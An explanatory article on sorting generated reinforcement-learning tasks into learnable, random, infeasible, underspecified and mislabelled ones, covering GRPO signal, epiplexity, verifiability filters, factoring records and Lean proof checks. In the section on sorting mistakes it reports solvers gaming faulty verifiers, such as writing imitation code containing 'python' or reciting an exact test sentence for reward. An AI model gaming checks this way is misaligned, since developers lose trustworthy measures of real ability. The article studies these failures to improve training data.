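# Telling learnable difficulty from irreducible randomness in generated training tasks

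## Why an unsolved task does not show what is wrong with it

Large language models improve partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model marks the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. People used to write most of the tasks. Programs and models now write many of them, far more than anyone could read, and the model in training fails a good share. Some of the failed tasks are hard but learnable, and developers most want to keep those. Others have a random outcome, an answer that no computer could find in time, wording that leaves out something essential, or a wrong answer key. The model can score zero on any of these tasks, so a zero doesn't show which kind it failed.

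### The training loop

A generator writes tasks, and a solver, the model in training, attempts them. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier checks whether the rollout succeeded. It may be an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. The pass rate p is the probability that a single rollout succeeds, and developers estimate it as the fraction of several rollouts that succeed.

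Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop of this sort without any human-written tasks. One language model both generates and solves the tasks. As generator, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it must predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The interpreter then checks the answer by running code again. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, so models can learn from generated tasks.

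The main reason to generate tasks is that strong models run out of existing ones they can still learn from. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each one eight times. It solved roughly four fifths of them all eight times. Generators can produce unlimited new problems, but Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that naive generation tends to yield tasks that are trivial, impossible or ill-posed. They counted a task as useful if the solver succeeded on one, two or three attempts out of eight. Before any special training, about 10% of their generator's coding tasks met this standard for a small solver and about 5% for a larger one.

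### What a solver learns from a group of attempts

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which the solver earns a reward only when a verifier confirms its answer. The reward is usually 1 or 0. A bare 1 says little until there is something to compare it with, and older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the solver, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that second model with a simpler yardstick. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts on the same task and compares each one with the group's average:

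advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update makes the successful text more likely and the seven failures slightly less likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task.

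Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when k of G rollouts succeed, the update is the product of a direction, which points from the failed rollouts towards the successful ones, and a multiplier √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is largest at an even split and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning that all its rollouts succeed or all fail. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In the corpus that Lu and colleagues pooled, the solver never solved another 6.3% of the problems, so it learned nothing from about 88% of them in total.

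### Five tasks

Five invented tasks cover the cases a developer has to sort.

- Task A is a competition algebra problem. The problem is sound and its key is right, and the solver currently gets it once in eight attempts.
- Task B asks for the result of a fair coin flip. The verifier flips a fresh coin for every attempt.
- Task C gives a value produced by a cryptographic hash function and asks for an input that produces it. Such a function turns any input into a short string almost instantly, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. An answer certainly exists, because the generator started from one, and checking a proposed answer takes a single run. The task has the same form as the find-the-input puzzles in *Absolute Zero*. It is infeasible.
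- Task D is a word problem with a fact missing: a baker fills six trays with rolls and sells 20, so how many are left? The key says 52, because the generator had twelve rolls to a tray in mind and never wrote it down. The task is unanswerable.
- Task E is a sound problem whose answer is 18 and whose key says 16. It is mislabelled.

Wrong keys like Task E's have ordinary causes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes two ways a verifier can reject right answers. The problem may have several right answers when the key lists only one, or the checker may fail to recognise the right answer in another notation.

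Only Task A could be learnable, and even it may not be. A task is learnable if a given solver improves on it under a given training method and budget. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found hard problems on which the solver's success rate stayed near zero during training, although it sometimes got them right. But *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that solvers do improve on such problems, at about a third of the usual rate.

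### The coin looks better than the algebra

If Tasks A and B each get eight rollouts, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that all eight will have the same result, and so give no training signal, about 34% of the time for Task A and 0.8% of the time for Task B. Averaged over many groups, the multiplier on the update is about 0.25 for Task A, the algebra problem, and 0.46 for Task B, the coin. A developer who looks for tasks with mixed results, or who ranks them by the popular score p(1 − p), will prefer the coin.

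On Task A, the successful rollout probably did something different, such as finding the right substitution, and making that more likely helps next time. On Task B, the coin flip, a rollout that said "heads" and won differs only in luck from one that said "heads" and lost. The next group of rollouts pushes the solver in a different direction. Because the flip does not depend on the answer, these pushes average out to zero and only add noise to training.

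Looking for pass rates below one half doesn't help either. A task that requires predicting three coin flips in order has a pass rate of one in eight, the same as Task A's.

### Zero has many causes

Every solver scores zero on Task C, however long it trains. A solver scores zero on Task D unless it happens to guess that a tray holds a dozen rolls. On Task E, a solver that has mastered the problem answers 18 every time and always scores zero, while a weaker solver sometimes answers 16 by mistake and earns a reward. Solvers also score zero on sound problems far beyond their ability, and on Task A in about a third of its groups.

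More rollouts help distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones, but only up to a point. A task with a pass rate of about 31% still has a one-in-twenty chance of producing eight straight failures. For 64 straight failures, the pass rate with the same chance is about 4.6%. No number of failures can distinguish a problem that the solver would get once in a million attempts from one that nobody can solve. The limit on response length also matters. On a subset of their corpus that left out most of the easy problems, Lu and colleagues raised that limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many had gone unsolved because the responses reached the lower limit.

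A task that a model never solves may be faulty or just too hard, and the zero success rate alone doesn't show which. Two recent studies of such tasks found nearly opposite causes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which the solver reads a bug report and hidden tests mark its fix. Among the tasks in their training sample that the solver never solved, about three quarters had a test that rejects correct fixes. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, started from 2,000 competition mathematics problems and found 147 that a small model failed 64 times out of 64. A stronger model solved 136 of them, so nearly all were sound problems that were too hard for the small model. Earlier screening probably explains much of the difference. Zhu and Han drew on a corpus that had already gone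 through a quality filter, whereas SWE-Gym's admission check establishes only that the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them.

Training for longer does not reliably show what is wrong with an unsolved task. Hard problems often earn zero reward for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable, according to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), and the rewards before then contain no information about which problems are close to being solved.

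### Uncertainty that data removes and uncertainty that it does not

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about an outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) comes from randomness in the process itself, so it remains even with more data.

A coin with an unknown bias has both. Let θ be its probability of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The variance of the next flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, splits into two parts:

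variance = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ = 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4

The 1/12 is epistemic, and a few thousand flips reduce it to almost nothing by revealing the bias. The 1/6 is aleatoric, the unpredictability that remains on average for someone who knows the bias exactly. A coin that everyone knows to be fair also has a variance of 1/4, but all of it is aleatoric. The two coins are equally unpredictable before the first flip and differ only in how further data affects predictions.

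The solver's uncertainty about Task A is epistemic and its uncertainty about Task B is aleatoric. The other three tasks fit this distinction less well. Task C has a fixed answer, so it isn't random in the ordinary sense, but it is effectively random for any solver with a realistic amount of computation. How to classify Task D depends on what counts as more data. Further attempts at the baker's problem reveal nothing about the trays except through the verifier's marks, but one added sentence would resolve the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues report a real example from SWE-Gym, where adding one sentence with the missing requirement to a programming task raised the solver's successes from zero in eight attempts to seven. Task E falls outside the distinction because the solver may have no doubt about the answer and be right.

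### What a sorting mistake costs

A developer can throw out a hard task that was sound, or keep a task that was bad.

The first mistake matters because hard tasks teach the most. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on either the tenth of a set of grade-school mathematics problems that each model failed most often or the tenth it failed least often. The hardest problems raised test accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points and the easiest by 3 to 15. The models were small and the problems easy by current standards, and the "hardest" problems were those with the lowest scores in five attempts, including some the model could sometimes solve. The hardest problems helped more because the groups of attempts at them continued to include both successes and failures for longer during training.

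Zhu and Han studied 147 problems that their solver had failed on every attempt. After 1,200 training steps with ordinary GRPO, more than three quarters of them still produced no success. When the solver saw the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 34%. Zhu and Han then trained on 128 of these problems, gradually withdrawing the hints. Their best method averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, against 44.3% for plain GRPO trained on all 2,000 problems. The comparison slightly favors their method, because plain GRPO had no access to the stronger model's solutions, but a filter that removes every task with no successes would have discarded all 128 problems.

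Keeping a bad task at least wastes computation. Eight rollouts on Task C teach the model nothing, and Wolf and colleagues note that a single rollout on a software task can take tens of minutes. The larger danger is a bad task that sometimes gives a reward. One SWE-Gym task is like Task D, except that a rollout can succeed by a lucky guess. Its bug report asks for a deprecation warning without giving the wording, and a hidden test demands one exact sentence. In a group of eight rollouts that Zhang and colleagues examined, all eight added the warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of the wording, so the update favoured reciting the original text over fixing the issue.

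Studies disagree about how much wrong answer keys harm RLVR. Several earlier ones reported that it tolerates them well, even when every key is wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those answers, training on wrong keys left a mathematics model 8 to 10% less accurate than training on clean ones. Keys made of random numbers left it less accurate than it was before training.

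Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation for the disagreement in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They planted faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed the solver's learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the solver learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier passed anything containing the word "python", the solver learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

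Task E has both faults, since its key rejects 18 and accepts 16. If 16 is a typing error that no solver would produce, the task only wastes rollouts. But if it comes from forgetting to carry a digit, the solver will sometimes produce it, earn a reward, and learn to make that mistake more often. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's main experiment were of this second kind, since they were mistakes that the same model had made before training.

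## Randomness as it looks to a learner with limited computation

Task C asks for an input that produces a given hash value. An answer exists, but no real solver does better than guessing. A measure of what solvers can learn from a source of tasks therefore has to account for how much computation they have, which the two standard measures of information do not do.

### Two measures that leave out computation

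Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome using the best code, which uses log₂ 1/P(x) bits for an outcome with probability P(x). An outcome with probability 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits. Entropy depends only on probabilities. Eight fair coin flips take 8 bits to record whether they come out as 11111111 or as 10011101, and a fixed answer takes 0 bits, however hard it is to find. So the answer to the algebra problem in Task A has zero entropy, as does the output of any fixed program run on a known input.

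Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It is low for a string with a simple pattern, such as a million alternating bits, which a few lines of code can print. A million coin flips almost never have a program much shorter than the flips themselves. But no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and it depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs. A very short program solves Task C by trying every possible input, even though the search would never finish in practice.

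Adding a time limit to that definition isn't enough, because some strings that look completely random come from programs that are short and fast but hard to find.

### Pseudorandom bits and one-way functions

A pseudorandom generator G is a program of this kind. It takes a short random seed of k bits and stretches it, by a fixed calculation, into n bits. The requirement is that no test D running in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of k) can tell the result from coin flips:

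| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | is negligible

Here s is a random seed, u is a string of n coin flips, and "negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this condition holds exactly when no fast algorithm can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance. For a solver that is shown a thousand such bits and asked for the next one, the task is the same as Task B, the coin flip.

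Cryptographers build pseudorandom generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. More exactly, if someone picks x at random and publishes f(x), a fast algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives f(x). Task C needs a hash function with this property. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on their existence.

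### Splitting data into structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the learner's time limit into the measure itself. Suppose someone wants to transmit a dataset X in as few bits as possible. They can first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then send X in the code that suits those probabilities. Only programs that run within T steps are allowed. The best one is

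P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own extra length. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program, |P*|, the epiplexity of the source (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that a learner with time T can extract. The remaining term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

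Take three sources that each produce a million bits.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | a small constant | about 1,000,000 |
| Pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed | 256 | a small constant | about 1,000,000 |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal chance | 1 | a small constant | a small constant |

The best program for the coin flips is a few instructions that give every string the same probability. No program can do better on average, so the message still needs a million bits. For the alternating pattern, a few instructions describe both possible strings, and one more bit picks between them.

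With unlimited time, a program could try all 2^256 seeds and find that the million pseudorandom bits contain only 256 bits of information, but a fast program cannot. Suppose a fast program could usually encode the pseudorandom bits in at least ten bits fewer than a million. There are so few codes that short that at most one coin-flip string in 1,024 can have one. Checking the length of the code would then be a fast test that tells pseudorandom bits from coin flips, and the definition of G rules out such tests. Finzi and colleagues make this argument precise by proving that if ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has, the time-bounded entropy exceeds n − 2 − nε, and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε.

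All three sources have low epiplexity, because a learner quickly learns a trivial pattern and learns nothing from noise. For a source with more to learn, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. This resembles the *Absolute Zero* tasks in which the solver predicts a program's output.

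Models learned Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, almost at once. They made no progress on Rule 30. Their error on Rule 54 kept falling slowly throughout training, and this rule had by far the highest epiplexity. The three programs differ only in an eight-entry table, so a developer reading them would have little reason to expect such different results.

Difficulty also depends on the direction of prediction. In another experiment, with only eight steps of Rule 30, a model's error reached the theoretical minimum when it predicted the output from the input, but stayed above the minimum when it had to predict the input from the output. A generator that asks both kinds of question about one program can therefore produce a learnable task and a much harder one.

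### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. The network's loss on an example is log₂ 1/P(example), the number of bits it would need to encode that example just before training on it. Their simplest estimate adds up how far each of these losses lies above the loss of the fully trained network:

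epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − loss on example i after all training)

On a graph, this is roughly the area under the loss curve and above its final level.

Suppose two invented sources each give answers from a list of 1,024 possibilities, so an untrained network starts with a loss of 10 bits per example. After 1,000 examples, the loss is 4 bits for both. For the first source, the loss falls in a straight line over the first 600 examples, so the area between the loss curve and its final level is ½ × 6 × 600 = 1,800 bits. The second source picks at random from just 16 of the possible answers. The network learns which 16 within 20 examples and then stops improving, so the area is ½ × 6 × 20 = 60 bits. The network has learned thirty times as much from the first source as from the second, even though the final loss is the same. Fair coin flips would give a flat line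 and an area of zero.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound. The argument behind it also shows that a program of the estimated length exists, but not that the program runs within the time limit. They offer a stricter method, in which a student network trains on data sampled from a teacher network, but it takes two to ten times as long. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, although the first tends to give values several times larger.

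A flat curve may also mean only that training stopped too soon. Finzi and colleagues trained a model to predict four steps of Rule 30 with some of the input cells hidden. The model learned to make predictions despite the missing cells, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with their number, as it would if the model were trying every way of filling them in. With enough hidden cells, any run of practical length would give a flat curve, even on data that the model could partly learn to predict in a longer run.

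### Why no fast test can find all the structure

If pseudorandom generators exist, no fast program can tell, for every source of tasks, whether its examples have structure or are noise. Such a program would have to report structure when given the output of a pseudorandom generator G, because a short program and a short seed produced every bit, and noise when given coin flips. It would then distinguish G's output from coin flips, which no fast test can do. The argument applies to every fast procedure, including training a model for a realistic number of steps and watching its loss.

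I think the distinction between pseudorandom and truly random bits hardly matters in practice when the test and the solver have similar amounts of computation. If no solver can learn anything from pseudorandom bits, a developer loses nothing by discarding them as noise.

It fails when the test uses much less compute than the training run, as a filter must. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have also built functions with weaker guarantees, including some that resist only attackers limited to about quadratic time. Data from such a function could look like noise to a quick test but still be learnable in a long training run. This is a worst-case result, though, and doesn't show how often ordinary generated tasks behave this way.

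A better reply is that the generator has the program and the seed as well as the data, and with those it can reproduce every bit. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, notes that a model can learn a great deal from simulated price paths, but that this learnable structure can collapse once the model has the simulator's source code.

Knowing how a task was generated helps tell learnable difficulty from randomness, but it isn't enough. If a generator builds a task from its answer, an answer must exist, which separates the algebra in Task A from the coin flip in Task B. Task C also has an answer, but the solver still can't find the input. Recognising Task C as hopeless also requires knowing how hard the generator's steps are to undo. Excluding standard hash functions may not be enough, because researchers believe that Rule 30, which fits on one line of code, is also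 hard to reverse.

### Learnable information in self-play

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to loops in which a model writes its own training tasks. It argues that such a loop keeps improving the solver only if each round of tasks contains more learnable structure than the last. Tasks that are too easy or too far beyond the solver have low epiplexity. Time-bounded entropy is low for the easy tasks and high for the hard ones, so the hard ones look like noise to the solver.

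Liu and colleagues tested the idea on the three kinds of coding task from *Absolute Zero*. In their first experiment, three Qwen models wrote the tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them, and the researchers estimated epiplexity from the losses. Stronger generators produced data with higher epiplexity. Reconstructing programs gave much higher values than predicting outputs or finding inputs.

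As the solver grew, the measured epiplexity rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to memorisation, which they think replaces learning patterns once a model is large enough. Another possible reason is that all these models had already trained on large amounts of code, so a bigger one may have had less left to learn.

The second experiment followed a 3-billion-parameter model through nine rounds of self-play. These are the epiplexity estimates for each round, in thousands of bits:

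| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the program | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Find the input | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
| Predict the output | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

Over the same rounds, the solver's average reward rose on all three kinds of task, most of all on find-the-input tasks, where it went from 0.15 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward can rise even when the data is unstable. The generator's reward for find-the-input tasks fell from −0.15 to −0.46, so their statement that rewards rose across all three kinds is not quite right.

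The epiplexity figures call for some caution because they jump between two levels, about 77 and 460 for reconstructing programs, and it would be odd for the tasks themselves to change sixfold and back again. The measurement method may be responsible. Liu and colleagues made several training passes over each dataset, computed the estimate after each one, and kept the value from the pass with the shortest total description. Because the estimate grows with each pass, a small change in the data could affect which pass is chosen and make the reported value jump. The experiment shows that reward and this estimate can diverge, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks were changing so drastically.

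### Limits of the measure

Epiplexity describes a source of data much better than a single task, because X in the definition is a whole dataset and the estimate needs a loss curve over many examples. A developer could use it to compare two generators, or to compare algebra problems with hash puzzles, but not to decide whether to keep a particular algebra problem.

The value also depends as much on the learner as on the data. It changes with the available computation and with what the model has already learned, so a developer would have to measure it again as the solver improves.

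Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful structure, though they have some evidence that the structure can be useful. They trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, and after further training those models were clearly better at judging who was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Learned structure can also be wrong. If an answer key repeats the same error throughout, a model can learn the error, and the falling loss counts as learned structure. Egashira and colleagues' verifier had this kind of regularity, since it accepted anything containing the word "python".

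The estimate also doesn't match RLVR, because it assumes that a model trains directly on the data, including the answers, whereas an RLVR solver is told only whether its own attempts are correct. If every attempt fails, the solver could learn nothing from a source that has a lot of structure.

### Infeasible tasks can become feasible

Which factoring problems a learner can solve depends on how much computation it has. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard enough that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. A generator can produce endless tasks of this type and check any answer with one multiplication.

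Whether a solver can factor a number depends on the number's size. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes software that factors a 100-digit number in under a minute on a single data-centre GPU. A 155-digit number took about 700 GPU-hours, some 50,000 times as much GPU time. A generator that picks the number of digits at random would produce both trivial and impossible tasks from the same template.

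Predictions about such tasks have been wrong before. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a challenge, and one of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that solving it would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, a group that included hobbyists and volunteers solved it in 1994.

The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits (250 digits) from February 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that this factorization took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, working with Anthropic's model Claude, factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying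 them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, with Claude adapting existing software to run on GPUs.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes these records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that the 2,048-bit numbers in common use are still about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number by the same method.

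New mathematics can also move the limit. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the methods or named the affected systems, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". Some tasks that a developer would have discarded as infeasible were therefore solvable all along, by a method that nobody had found.

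## Checking that a task has an answer before anyone attempts it

Developers can use information about how the generator built a task to discard faulty tasks before running any rollouts on them. A verifiability filter checks that a task is well formed, that an answer exists, and that the verifier can grade attempts at it. Evidence that an answer exists can come from program execution, a reference solution, a document, a formal proof, or agreement among several solvers.

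### Running the program

In *Absolute Zero*, the generator proposes a Python program and an input. Zhao and colleagues run the program on that input and reject it if it raises an error or returns nothing. They also reject programs that use any of fifteen forbidden modules and functions, including random, time, hashlib and bcrypt, and programs whose outputs differ between two runs. If a program passes these checks, its output becomes the answer key.

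The interpreter computes the key, so a wrong key like Task E's can't arise. Puzzles with several answers cause no trouble either, because when the solver has to find an input, the verifier runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any that gives the right output.

Running a program twice reveals randomness only if the two outputs differ. If the possible outputs have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the program passes with probability q₁² + q₂² + …. A program that outputs a fair coin flip passes half the time, and one that gives a different output once in a hundred runs passes 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computation, but five would reduce the coin-flip program's chance of passing to one in sixteen.

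Both runs also happen in the same Python process. Python changes the order of a set of strings each time it starts, so a program that prints the set can give the same output twice in one process and a different output in the next.

The ban on the random module blocks the simplest way to write Task B, the coin flip, but the list of banned modules omits other sources of random numbers in Python, such as the secrets module. If a coin flip gets through as a predict-the-output task, the answer key records the result of one flip. The solver can then raise its pass rate from one half to one by memorising that result, which helps it with nothing else.

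The ban on hashlib similarly blocks the usual form of Task C, the hash puzzle. But a generator can write out a hash function in ordinary arithmetic, or use many steps of Rule 30, the cellular automaton that researchers believe is hard to reverse. Such a program runs without errors and always gives the same output, so it passes and joins a pool of valid tasks, whether or not the solver succeeds on it. The training loop uses this pool to fill incomplete batches and to give the generator examples, so an infeasible task can come back repeatedly.

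When a task asks for a program, the solver sees half of the input-output pairs and a short message from the generator. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs, so the message has to indicate which one is intended. The filter checks the outputs but not the message, so a vague message can make the task unanswerable even when every output is correct.

### Writing the solution before the problem

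Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether a problem statement in English matches the program. *BenchEvolver* (2026) deals with this by writing the solution before the problem statement. It starts from a programming problem that current models solve easily, and a model rewrites the reference solution so that it needs a harder algorithm. The model then writes a problem statement to fit the new program, and running the program on test inputs gives the expected outputs.

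One of the original problems gives an array of numbers with an allowed range for each position. The solver must count the arrays that keep the same differences between neighbours and stay within the ranges. Every such array is the original shifted by a constant, so the solver only has to intersect the ranges. The harder version replaces the differences with XOR, an operation on binary digits. The allowed starting values no longer form a single range, so the old method fails.

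To check that the statement matches the reference solution, a model that sees only the statement writes a second, brute-force program, and a language model that also sees only the statement predicts the outputs of the public examples. If the reference solution, the brute-force program and the predictions disagree, the system tries to repair the faulty part, and it rejects the task if three repairs don't resolve the disagreement. This should catch most omissions like the one in Task D, the baker's problem, because neither checker has access to the missing fact. In programming problems the missing fact is often a rule for breaking ties, so the instructions require the statement writer to spell out any such rule.

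Writing the solution before the problem statement makes a large difference. With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, the solution-first method produced at least one accepted harder problem from 45 of 65 starting problems, compared with 29 for a version that wrote the statement first. In a later review, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 97.7% of the accepted solution-first problems valid, compared with 79.3% of the accepted statement-first problems. If this one model's judgement is reliable, about a fifth of the statement-first problems that passed the filters were still faulty.

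The brute-force program is often too slow for large test cases. *BenchEvolver* treats a timeout as inconclusive, so the expected outputs for those cases depend on the reference solution alone. Brute force also doesn't suit scientific programming tasks, so a model instead gets three attempts to solve each task from the statement, and the best attempt must pass at least half of the hidden tests. The paper presents this check as a way to find gaps in the statement, not to confirm the science, because the model may make the same mistakes as the reference solution.

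The resulting tasks were useful for training. Training gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, on 880 original problems raised its best score on hard held-out problems from 40.0% to 45.1%. Adding 586 problems that the same model had generated raised the best score to 48.7%.

*ReverseMath* (2026) builds math problems from known answers. It takes a solved problem, hides one of its numbers, and makes that number the new answer. For example, suppose a baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each, sells 20, and has 52 left. The reversed problem states that 52 are left and hides the number of rolls per tray, so its answer must be twelve.

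The reversed problem can still be faulty. For example, reversing "what is the square of −3?" gives a question with two answers. *ReverseMath* has a language model solve each reversed problem, and keeps the problem only if the model finds a single answer that matches the hidden number and the wording doesn't give that number away.

### Taking the answer from a hidden document

In most subjects, no interpreter can compute the answer. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from documents instead. The generator reads a passage, writes a question about it, and extracts the answer from the text. The solver, which is the same model, gets only the question. A model that invents both question and answer can train on its own mistakes, so *SPICE* uses the passage as an outside source of facts. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and reasoning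 benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, a larger gain than comparable training loops produced without documents.

The validity check tests only whether a question has the right format and whether software can parse it. It does not confirm that the answer follows from the passage or that the passage is correct. The generator gets up to 1,024 attempts per document to produce at least one valid question.

The prompt requires the question to be solvable without the document, but the generator has just read the document and can easily leave out a needed fact. Suppose a passage about a bakery mentions that each tray holds twelve rolls, and the question omits this. The key of 52 is correct for anyone who has read the passage, but the solver gets Task D.

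In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) train solvers that can search for documents and so may find missing facts. Their generator first picks an answer, such as a person or a place. Software then follows a chain of documents that leads to that answer and saves the sentence that supports each link. The generator writes its question from this chain, and a further check discards questions that reveal the answer or lack support.

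The chain shows that the answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit them too. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that when every attempt fails, the cause may be a wrong target answer, an ambiguous question or insufficient evidence.

A question can also have a clear answer that the solver's search engine can't find. *S³-R1* (2026) uses a fairly weak engine that matches words rather than meanings. To filter the questions, the generator answers each one using 40 documents returned by this engine, and the filter keeps the question if that answer shares enough words with a reference answer. Requiring an exact match would have discarded too many questions.

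### Proving the statement or its negation

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Developers still have to close some loopholes, so *ProofEvolve* (2026) rejects proofs that contain placeholders for missing steps or rely on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It limits each check to 300 seconds.

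The kernel confirms that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the original problem. Language models often translate the problems into Lean, and some of their mistakes make a statement trivial. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven suspicious patterns, including theorems that hold whatever the original problem was because their whole conclusion is "True".

Other mistakes make the statement false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false statements passed several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a human found counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof keeps failing.

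If a problem has one correct answer, two different answers can't both be provable. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this to detect bad translations into Lean. In one test, two provers together proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and two different answers for 5.4%. So nearly 12% of the statements that would have passed an ordinary proof check were demonstrably wrong. When a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the translating, the method flagged only 1.8% of all problems.

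When a prover can't prove a statement, it can try to prove the negation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a case in which a faulty translation produced the statement that four different single-digit primes add up to 190. The only such primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17, and the prover showed that the statement was false. A single counterexample disproves a statement about all objects of some kind. *AutoGraphForge* (2026), which generates conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines), therefore searches for counterexamples before it attempts any proofs.

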